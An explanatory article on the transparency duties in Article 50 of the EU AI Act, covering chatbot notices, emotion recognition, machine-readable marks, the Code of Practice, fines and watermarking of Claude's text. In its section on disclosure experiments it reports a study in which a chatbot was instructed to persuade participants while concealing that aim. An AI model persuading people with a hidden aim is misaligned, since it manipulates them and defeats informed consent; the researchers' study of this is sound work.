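# Article 50 of the EU AI Act: transparency duties for chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes

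## What Article 50 requires, of whom, and since when

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies, public bodies and other organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, when a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by their biometric features, and when AI has made or altered certain images, recordings and texts. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026; "the Guidelines") give the fullest interpretation of the article. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

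The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. The top tier is a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring. The second is high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, whose makers face heavy duties of testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 50 covers the third tier, and the fourth, which is everything else, carries hardly any duties. Most people call the third tier "limited risk", but the European Commission describes its systems as "posing transparency risks". The Commission's name is better, because "limited" suggests that nothing in this tier can be very dangerous.

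The Act's tiers overlap. For example, anyone who uses emotion recognition must notify people under Article 50, but the Act also lists the technology as high-risk and, with narrow exceptions, bans it in workplaces and schools. An employer outside those exceptions would break the law even after posting a notice. More generally, Recital 137 states that complying with Article 50 does not make a use lawful. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the images are labelled.

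### The four duties

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional use. "Authority" here means deciding whether to use the system, for what and how, and does not require control of the technology. Providers owe the first two duties in the table, and deployers owe the other two. The last duty has separate rules for deepfakes (roughly, realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would pass as authentic) and for text.

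| Provision | Who owes it | What triggers it | What to disclose | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | A system intended to interact directly with people | That the person is dealing with an AI system | The AI nature of the exchange is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | A system that generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text | AI origin, in a machine-readable mark that software can detect | Help with standard editing, or no substantial change to the input |
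| Article 50(3) | Deployer | Use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people | That the system is in operation | Use that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
| Article 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | Use of AI to make or alter a deepfake | AI origin, in a label that people can perceive | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
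| Article 50(4), text | Deployer | AI-made or AI-altered text, published to inform the public on matters of public interest | AI origin, in a label that people can perceive | Human review or editorial control, with a person or organisation holding editorial responsibility |

The exception for crime-fighting applies to all the duties, with small differences in wording. Under Article 50(1), however, a system that the public can use to report a crime must still be identified as AI. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but an open-source chatbot or image generator is subject to the same transparency duties as a commercial one. The Act does not cover systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research.

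Article 50(5) requires all of this information to be given in a clear and distinguishable way, no later than a person's first interaction or exposure, and in line with the accessibility rules that already apply to the product or service. The Commission reads "clear" as noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from the surrounding content. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice under several layers of menus does not meet this standard. "First" applies to each person separately. A chatbot must give its notice at least once at the start of every session, and a deepfake must be labelled for every new viewer. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, a label only at the beginning is not enough.

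### One advertisement, several roles

A company that builds an image-generating chatbot and offers it in the EU under its own name is a provider. It must design the chatbot so that users learn they are dealing with AI, and it must mark every image so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Both duties apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the service.

An advertising agency then uses the chatbot to make a picture of a famous actor drinking a brand of coffee that the actor has never tasted. The picture looks like a photograph, so it is a deepfake, and the agency, as deployer, has to label it. The designer who typed the prompt is not a separate deployer, because employees act under the agency's authority. An agency in New York would also have to label the picture if it intended the advertisement to run in Europe. The machine-readable mark that the chatbot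 put into the file does not satisfy the agency's duty, because people looking at the advertisement cannot see it.

The European Commission does not count the coffee company as a deployer if it only ordered an advertisement and left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. If the company made those decisions itself, it probably is a deployer. A website that only displays the finished advertisement is not a deployer. If the agency retrains the image generator on its own material and puts the result into service under its own name, it also becomes the provider of a new system and must mark the system's output as well as label the advertisement. If it shows the advertisement on a screen with a camera that reads the emotions of passers-by, it must notify them under Article 50(3). Other law determines whether the agency may use the actor's face at all.

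### From the 2021 proposal to December 2026

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 included duties for chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. During the negotiations, after image generators and ChatGPT had become widely used, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a rule on machine-readable marks and a duty to label certain texts.

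The Act lacks the technical detail needed for marking and labelling, so in September 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, began work on a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, six independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants. The Commission published the finished code on 10 June 2026.

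The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept the start date for the transparency duties, except that providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). For example, the provider of an older chatbot that also generates images had to ensure from August that users were told it was AI, but could leave its images unmarked until December. The provider of a chatbot released on 3 August had to meet both duties immediately.

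The Omnibus grants this grace period to systems "placed on the market" before August. The Commission's Guidelines describe it as covering systems placed on the market "or put into service", which would also include a generator that a company had built only for its own use. The regulation is the binding text, so a company that relied on the Guidelines' wider wording took a risk.

Deepfakes and other AI outputs from before 2 August 2026 need no mark or label, though the Commission encourages holders of unlabelled deepfakes to add labels where the effort is reasonable. For texts on matters of public interest, the duty depends on the date of publication, so an article that an AI system wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies.

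On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved the content of the draft Guidelines but did not formally adopt them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that formal adoption would follow once all the translations were ready, and that the Guidelines would apply only from then. Article 50 therefore took effect before the Guidelines formally did. On the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the Commission now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission last updated the page on 5 November 2026, so it may have adopted them in early November, but the page gives no adoption date and mentions no change from the July text. The delay makes little practical difference to companies, since their duties come from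 the Act.

### Supervisors, complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which each member state designates to police products and AI systems, do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the rules may complain, even if the breach did not affect them. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

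The Omnibus enlarged the AI Office's share of supervision. The Office alone supervises AI systems that rest on a general-purpose model (one that can serve many tasks, like those behind the well-known chatbots) where the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include certain systems of police forces and banks. The Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. In the coffee example, the AI Office would check the chatbot's notice and marks if the chatbot ran on the company's own model. A national authority would check the agency's label on the same picture.

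National authorities that suspect a breach within the AI Office's jurisdiction can ask it to investigate, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, accept binding commitments from a company instead of ruling against it, and impose daily penalty payments on companies that defy its orders. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including those under Article 50, and name the parties.

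For large companies, breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure is the maximum, so an agency with a turnover of EUR 4 million could be fined at most EUR 120,000.

The European Parliament and Council extended the more lenient rule to small mid-caps, firms slightly too large to count as medium-sized enterprises. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 120 million can now be fined at most EUR 3.6 million, instead of EUR 15 million under the rule for large companies. These amounts are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional.

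### What signing the Code changes

The Code has one section for providers, on marks and their detection, and one for deployers, on labels. An organisation that signs a section accepts every commitment in it. The Code does not cover the chatbot notice or the notice about emotion recognition, so those two duties apply in the same way to signatories and non-signatories.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Supervisors will therefore focus on whether signatories have done what the Code prescribes, and may treat that as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. The Commission presents this as legal certainty, but the legislators wrote in the recitals of the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Signing makes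 an inspection more predictable, but a signatory cannot simply point to its signature and leave the authority to prove that it has not complied.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its measures are adequate, and different national authorities may each judge that for themselves. The European Commission warns in *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that non-signatories should also expect more requests for information. They may have to produce a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code, so in practice the Code becomes the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

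The European Commission (2026) listed 266 organisations as signatories on 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section, so 56 signed both. An earlier figure of about 190 was the count at the end of July, and its similarity to the number of participants in the drafting (187) is a coincidence.

The providers on the list include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so much of the mainstream market has committed itself. Midjourney, xAI and ElevenLabs, whose tools make images, video or cloned voices, are not on it. The range of deployers is patchier. It includes Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and many advertising agencies, but the news publishers are mostly Lithuanian and Greek. Publishers may see little reason to join, because an article needs no label if a human has properly reviewed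 it and an editor takes responsibility for it.

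## Notices to people who talk to an AI or are subject to emotion recognition

The Code does not cover the notices under Article 50(1) and (3), so companies have to choose their own methods. In its FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission asks them to take the Guidelines into account.

### Which systems need a notice

Article 50(1), though often called the chatbot rule, applies to every AI system intended to interact directly with natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies). The European Commission breaks this phrase into four conditions, and a system needs a notice only if it meets all four.

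The duty to notify people applies only to AI systems, which rules out an out-of-office email or a fixed set of automatic replies. The system must also be intended to interact, so people must be able to give it input and it must respond in context. The exchange can be written, spoken or physical, and the AI can start it. Spam filters and door locks that recognise faces do not qualify. The line is not always clear. One prompt with one reply can be enough, but the Commission also excludes route planners that answer a single query, presumably because they lack the "genuine conversational or responsive character" it looks for.

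The duty in Article 50(1) applies only when a person interacts directly with an AI system. If a customer service employee uses AI to draft a reply, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. But a company cannot avoid the duty merely by giving its staff the power to step in. If a helpdesk mixes automatic answers with human ones, it has to identify the automatic ones.

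Finally, the system must interact with a person, whether a consumer or a professional. The duty does not cover robots in a closed factory hall or programs that exchange data only with each other.

### Sufficient notice, and when to repeat it

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A chatbot can open with a sentence identifying it as AI, a website can show a banner next to the text box, and a telephone system can play a spoken statement. A distinctive tone may help callers with impaired vision, but the Commission does not accept a tone alone as notice.

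Like a line in the terms and conditions, several other measures are not sufficient notice on their own. Users cannot see an invisible watermark, and the word "assistant" is ambiguous because humans can be assistants too. "Services on this website use AI" does not specify which services, and "this system uses LLMs" means little to anyone who has never heard of a large language model. A provider whose system is open to the general public must also design the notice for children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

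The Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings. These include conversations with children and other vulnerable people, financial, legal or health advice, and long exchanges in which users may be in distress. They also include AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance and may come to depend on. In any setting, the system must disclose that it is AI if a user asks or seems confused about it. The Commission also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often, so adding notices does not always improve compliance.

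### When the AI is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if, in the circumstances, it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. This test comes from EU consumer law, where the standard is what an average consumer would understand. The provider must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice. It must be able to demonstrate its conclusion.

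The Commission accepts the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". Most people know that chatbots exist, but they may not recognise one when they talk to it. A provider cannot use the exception if the audience includes vulnerable people to whom the AI would be less obvious.

A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, because developers have no reason to expect a human to be writing the suggestions. It would probably need a notice if its provider opened it to schoolchildren. A public helpdesk bot needs a notice because customers may think an employee is answering. Characters in a single-player video game can qualify for the exception, but a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal does not.

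Consumer law can still require disclosure when the exception applies. For example, a company that sells subscriptions to an AI companion may have to tell customers before they sign up that the service runs on AI.

### Agents that deal with other people

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or negotiating a contract, and may contact other people to do so. The Commission expects agents to disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. The second requirement goes beyond the official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's reason is that someone who makes a deal with an agent needs to know who is accountable for it. That is sensible, but a provider could fairly argue that the law doesn't require it, and only the Court of Justice could settle the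 question.

When a provider releases an agent, it often cannot know whom the agent will interact with. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a restaurant table. The agent might fill in a form that only software reads, write to the owner, or negotiate with the restaurant's own agent, which then consults a waiter. The Commission therefore wants providers to design the agent's architecture and instructions so that the agent discloses that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

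The agent should also identify itself as AI to the user who gave the instructions. It should do so at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets, which can store electronic proof of who an agent is and what it may do, could make these disclosures verifiable.

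### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) binds the deployer, such as a shop that installs a camera, not the company that made the system. An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Software that judges a customer's mood only from the wording of an email does not qualify, because wording is not biometric data. A biometric categorisation system sorts people into groups, for example by age or gender. The Act excludes categorisation that is a strictly necessary technical part of another commercial service.

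The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children and people whose recordings it analyses later. The Commission's examples are a pop-up before a computer game that captures players' emotions, and a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age.

Article 50 does not require the deployer to explain why it is using the system. A shop could put up a sign saying that emotion recognition is in use without revealing whether it wants to test a window display or identify customers who are ready to buy. But data protection law requires the shop to disclose its purpose, and the shop can combine the two notices.

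The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education does not cover systems intended for medical or safety reasons. An employer might be allowed to use a system that detects distress for a medical purpose, but not one that checks whether staff seem enthusiastic. Unlike emotion recognition, biometric categorisation is not always high-risk, but every use that the Act permits requires a notice.

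The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027, sixteen months after Article 50 took effect. Until then, a shop has to tell customers that it is reading their emotions, but no one has to comply with the high-risk rules.

The gap could last much longer for some systems. Systems on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly on or after that date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system indefinitely while doing little more than giving notice.

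Under the wording of this transitional rule, "this Regulation", not just its chapter on high-risk systems, applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant change. Taken literally, that would also exempt those systems from the duty to give notice until such a change. The European Commission does not seem to read it that way, since the only grace period it recognises under Article 50 is for machine-readable marks.

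### Exceptions for law enforcement

Article 50(1) exempts AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, because an undercover system would be useless if it had to tell people it was an AI. In the Commission's view, the law does not have to name a particular system, but it must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and protect the rights of third parties. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exemption.

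Whether an AI system must be identified depends on the particular use. If a police force used one system both to talk to suspects under cover and to answer general questions from the public, it could hide the system's nature only from the suspects. The duty to identify AI systems that take crime reports from the public applies to a bank's fraud hotline as well as a police chatbot.

The exception for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation differs in two ways. It applies if the general rules on police powers permit the use, even if no law expressly authorises secret use. But it covers only detection, prevention and investigation, not prosecution. None of the exceptions changes the rules on evidence or on what the authorities must tell a defendant.

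### Experiments on telling people

In the week before Article 50(1) took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice it requires. They had 1,500 adults in the UK each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot and measured their support for the policy before and after. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade them with facts and to conceal that aim. One group saw no notice. The second saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and the third also read the chatbot's instructions.

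The label made practically no difference. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 12.6 points without it and by 13.1 points with it. Participants who had read the instructions moved by only 6.3 points, and they also rated the conversation as more manipulative. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they already knew what it said. In the group without a label, at least 98% also said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

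These results do not mean that providers could treat every chatbot as obviously an AI. Adults who take part in online surveys are a narrower audience than the public, which includes young children. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment could not measure whether a notice leads people to end the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and tested only one model.

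A notice can have more effect when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, with about 550 participants. All except a control group debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. The researchers told some of them that it was an AI, and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The chatbot used the same prompt in both cases. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label, and by nearly twice as much with the human label.

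Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and such sceptics may be harder to persuade in general. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded participants had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to the rest, and a difference in gender did not account for the result.

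The finding also conflicts with an earlier paper, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), which used a nearly equivalent method on conspiracy theories in general and found no meaningful difference between the labels. To explain the difference, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about their sources when their health is at stake, or that they have become warier of chatbots. If their result holds, disclosure weakens honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

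Disclosure once had a much larger effect in sales. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that in the first large-scale experiment on AI sales, by Luo and colleagues, disclosure reduced purchase rates by over 79%. That experiment predates today's chatbots, and customers who already expect a bot may react less strongly.

Labels can also affect how close people feel to a conversation partner. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany took part in a 15-minute exchange of increasingly personal questions and answers, with replies from either humans or an AI model. Participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, but still felt closer than at the start.

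This is weak evidence about companion chatbots. The researchers collected all the replies in advance, used PaLM 2, an older Google model, for the AI replies, and excluded students with mental health problems. A 15-minute first meeting also differs greatly from a months-long relationship.

### Reminders to lonely or distressed users

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could harm those it is supposed to protect. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people who form bonds with chatbots already know that they are not human, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends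 to deepen attachment, so a reminder that it is not human could strengthen the bond.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could also hurt them. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel even lonelier after the reminder. Campos-Castillo warned in an interview (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*) that in extreme cases a user might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. She and Laestadius have not shown that reminders cause such harm, and they call for research on when to send them and how to word them. Supporters of reminders also lack good evidence that reminders prevent dependence.

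Legislators have already acted without that evidence. Under a New York law that Higley describes, companion chatbots must repeat at least every three hours that they are not human and cannot feel human emotion. California has a similar law that focuses more narrowly on minors. The Commission sees a particular need for reminders where users "may express or experience emotional distress", but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most damage in those situations. The Commission also asks for disclosures that suit the context, so a provider could reasonably delay a reminder during a crisis and direct the user to human help first.

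The Commission describes the purpose of Article 50(1) as enabling people to make informed decisions and to judge how far to trust what they hear. On that view, a notice can succeed without changing behaviour, because a user who knows that the companion is an AI and chooses to keep talking to it has made an informed decision. This is a strong argument for the first notice and for a truthful answer whenever a user asks, but a much weaker one for repeating the notice every few hours to an adult who has never been in doubt. Reminders make more sense for users who may lose track of what they are talking to, such as young children or people with dementia.

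## Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and how they are detected

Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative AI system to put a machine-readable mark on the system's output and to make that output detectable as AI-made. The European Commission does not accept one without the other, so every marking technique needs a matching detector. A detector is software that checks content for the mark and reports the result in terms people can understand. People receive this information only when they choose to check the content. The duty also covers content that mixes human and AI work.

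Marks and detectors must together meet four criteria, which the Commission defines as follows:

- Effective: they detect the provider's marks and enable people to distinguish the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: they make that distinction accurately under normal conditions, across the whole variety of content the system produces.
- Robust: they remain accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
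- Interoperable: they work across different systems and companies, so that people can detect AI content whichever technique its provider used.

Providers must meet these criteria only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Feasibility does not depend on a provider's own resources, so a small company cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse. But no provider has to use a technique that is unavailable or still experimental.

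### Outputs that need no mark

The Act exempts standard editing and minor changes from the marking requirement. The Commission's examples include spellchecking, noise reduction, blurring faces and translation, although in translation the system generates every word. Summarising a text or replacing a face requires a mark.

The Commission also excludes source code, including comments integral to it, and output that machines exchange without any person seeing it. Single words and image captions need no mark either. In film or game production, only the final output needs one. An industrial or business tool is exempt only if its output is strictly technical and meant for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and appropriate safeguards keep it there. Maintenance instructions that a factory's system writes for the factory's engineers could qualify.

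The Act does not list these further exclusions. The Commission infers them from the purpose of the duty, which is to protect people from deception, but a court could read the word "text" more broadly.

The duty to mark AI-generated content applies to open-source systems, but not to a developer that releases only a model, without a finished system around it. If another company builds a chatbot on that model, that company must ensure the chatbot's output is marked. The Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking, since this makes compliance easier for everyone who uses the model.

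### What signatories of the Code must do

The final Code published by the European Commission requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. One is signed metadata, which is information attached to the file with a cryptographic signature. The other is an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content. The Code requires both because no single technique yet meets all four criteria. A signatory may switch to one technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well.

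Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no mark. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models produce.

Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, and must open them to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society organisations. Signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable. Whoever runs a detector must delete the submitted content immediately after the check.

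Signatories must test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, including on content that has been compressed, cropped, photographed from a screen, paraphrased or translated. The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they decide whether to involve outside experts.

Signatories must follow established metadata standards from the start, but have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can do so through a common access method, a shared detector, or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Without interoperability, someone who wants to know whether any AI system made a picture may have to try one company's detector after another.

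Small and medium-sized firms must apply the same marks as larger firms, but they can keep their documentation and staff training proportionate to their size. Like any signatory, they can also rely on marks, detectors and test results from a model developer or a specialist supplier, which probably helps them more than the allowance for their size.

### How signed metadata works and how it is lost

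An image generator can add a note to the file identifying the image as AI-generated. Software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the note and the hash with the provider's private key. A detector checks the signature against the provider's public certificate and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the image or the note, the check fails.

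The best-known standard for such notes is C2PA, which camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use. The Code encourages signatories to add further details about a file's origin, following relevant standards. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, takes these to be C2PA and a related standard.

A valid signature is strong evidence, because nobody can forge it without the key. But the note is stored alongside the picture and can be lost. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting or re-saving a file can strip the note, and a screenshot does not carry it over. Some online platforms also remove it. The signature can reveal that a note was changed, but not that one is missing, because a file that has lost its note looks the same as one that never had one. The second layer, the watermark, is meant for these cases.

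### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses such choices to leave a pattern that only someone with a secret key can find.

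Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based, runs a small tournament between candidate tokens. A simplified version has one round:

1. The software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. They may turn out to be the same token.
2. The secret key, combined with the preceding few tokens, gives each distinct token a 0 or a 1. This works like a coin toss that anyone with the key can repeat.
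3. The candidate with the higher number wins. If the numbers are equal, chance decides.

The detector uses the key to recompute the number for each token in a text, and takes the average. Text without the watermark averages 0.5. In marked text, the average depends on how often the two candidates differ. If they are the same token, there is no contest and the expected score is 0.5. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four, so the expected score is 0.75. The candidates coincide with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible tokens. This gives the formula in Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*:

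expected score = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − Σp²)

With two equally likely tokens, the expected score is 0.625. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.505, because the two candidates are nearly always the same token.

Over 200 independent tokens, unmarked text would contain about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. The first kind of marked text would contain about 125, which is 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and the second, predictable kind would contain about 101, which is only 0.14 above. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts needs a score about 2.3 standard deviations above chance, so it would usually flag the first kind and hardly ever the second. Because the signal grows only with the square root of the length, the second kind would need more than 600 times as many tokens to stand out as clearly as the first.

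Two different candidates are equally likely to win the tournament before the key assigns their numbers, so each token's overall probability stays the same and unusual words do not become more likely. Real systems run several rounds, which strengthens the signal, but predictable text carries little of it. Rewriting and translation weaken the mark because they replace the tokens that carry it.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

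According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text in every product. Anthropic did not explain the method until three days later, and in the meantime people speculated about invisible characters.

By then the objections had spread, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the objections into four claims: that the watermark makes the output worse, especially code; that it secretly identifies users; that anyone can easily remove it; and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other, and research on the published method supports neither, since the mark largely survives light edits but not a thorough rewrite.

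Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and contains nothing that identifies a user. Outsiders can check only the second of these claims on Claude itself, and Nemecek and colleagues report that it holds.

The evidence that watermarking doesn't reduce text quality comes mainly from Google's own comparison of user ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, which found no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Anthropic has cited internal testing but published no figures. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects instead that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Average ratings can't be used to resolve that objection, because a writer may care about a difference that most readers never notice.

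The assurance about identity is harder to check. The published method carries no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test could detect this, though they do not suggest that Anthropic does it.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that when press officers use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts, the text could carry an AI mark. This is unlikely for light corrections, because the mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, and Anthropic says that a few corrections may be too little to detect. But a translation carries the full watermark, even though the Commission would not require one. The mark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily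 edited someone else's.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why an EU law should lead a company to mark content worldwide when it can apply this kind of watermark without retraining the model. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

### A test on two open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can switch off Claude's watermark to compare answers with and without it, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it. Between the two unmarked answers, they changed only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, to measure how much answers vary by chance.

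The watermark caused no measurable loss of quality in prose. It changed the text no more than a new random seed did, and an AI judge that was not told which answer was marked showed almost no preference.

On 364 programming problems, the share of correct solutions rose by 0.4 percentage points for Gemma, which is within the range of chance, and fell by 3.1 points for Llama, which is probably a real but small decline. The users who worried about code were therefore partly right, though the effect was much smaller than protesters implied.

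Detection was weaker than the debate had suggested. Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts (the false-positive rate). It then recognised 39% of marked prose texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did little better than chance, partly because the programs were short and partly because code leaves a model few free choices. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

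Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each, of which 100 carry the mark. The detector flags 39 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 unmarked texts, so about four out of five flagged texts are marked. If only 10 of the 1,000 carried the mark, the detector would find about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so most of the flagged texts would be unmarked. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore lead to many false accusations when marked texts are rare.

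These figures do not measure how well Anthropic's or Google's own detector works. The models were small, the texts were in English, and the detector used a simple average. A trained detector might do better.

Nemecek and colleagues also apply the duty to code, and conclude that providers may be failing to meet it there. The Commission excludes source code, so under its interpretation poor detection in code does not breach the duty.

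### Can anyone verify compliance?

Some critics doubt that the duty suits the technology. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, describe "structural gaps" in Article 50(2). One is the lack of a common format for marking text that people and AI systems have written together. For example, an AI system may draft a fact-checking verdict that editors then revise several times, until nobody can tell who wrote what. Another gap is that the law requires reliability from models that can answer the same question differently each time.

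They wrote before the final Code and the Guidelines came out, and these documents weaken the second point. The Commission applies "reliable" to the marks and their detection, not to the model's answers, and a detector can work accurately on varied output. The gap for mixed text remains because the Commission does not require providers to record a full history of who changed what, and the Code allows but does not require detectors to show which parts are AI-made.

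Nemecek and colleagues accept that the technology works within limits, but object that outsiders cannot verify the companies' claims. They want providers to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and let accredited auditors inspect how they manage their keys. They also call for a shared test protocol and a common way to query every provider's detector. The Code partly meets the last request with its February deadline. It also obliges signatories to give regulators documentation and access to their marks and detectors on a reasoned request, so regulators can examine what the public cannot. But they will struggle to compare the results if each company sets its own benchmarks.

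Delbianco and colleagues argue that auditing is possible even though no watermark is unbreakable. The law requires only what is feasible, so a provider could state in advance which kinds of text its detector handles, after how much editing, and with what error rates. The detector would then report "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the provider and for wrongly ruling it out.

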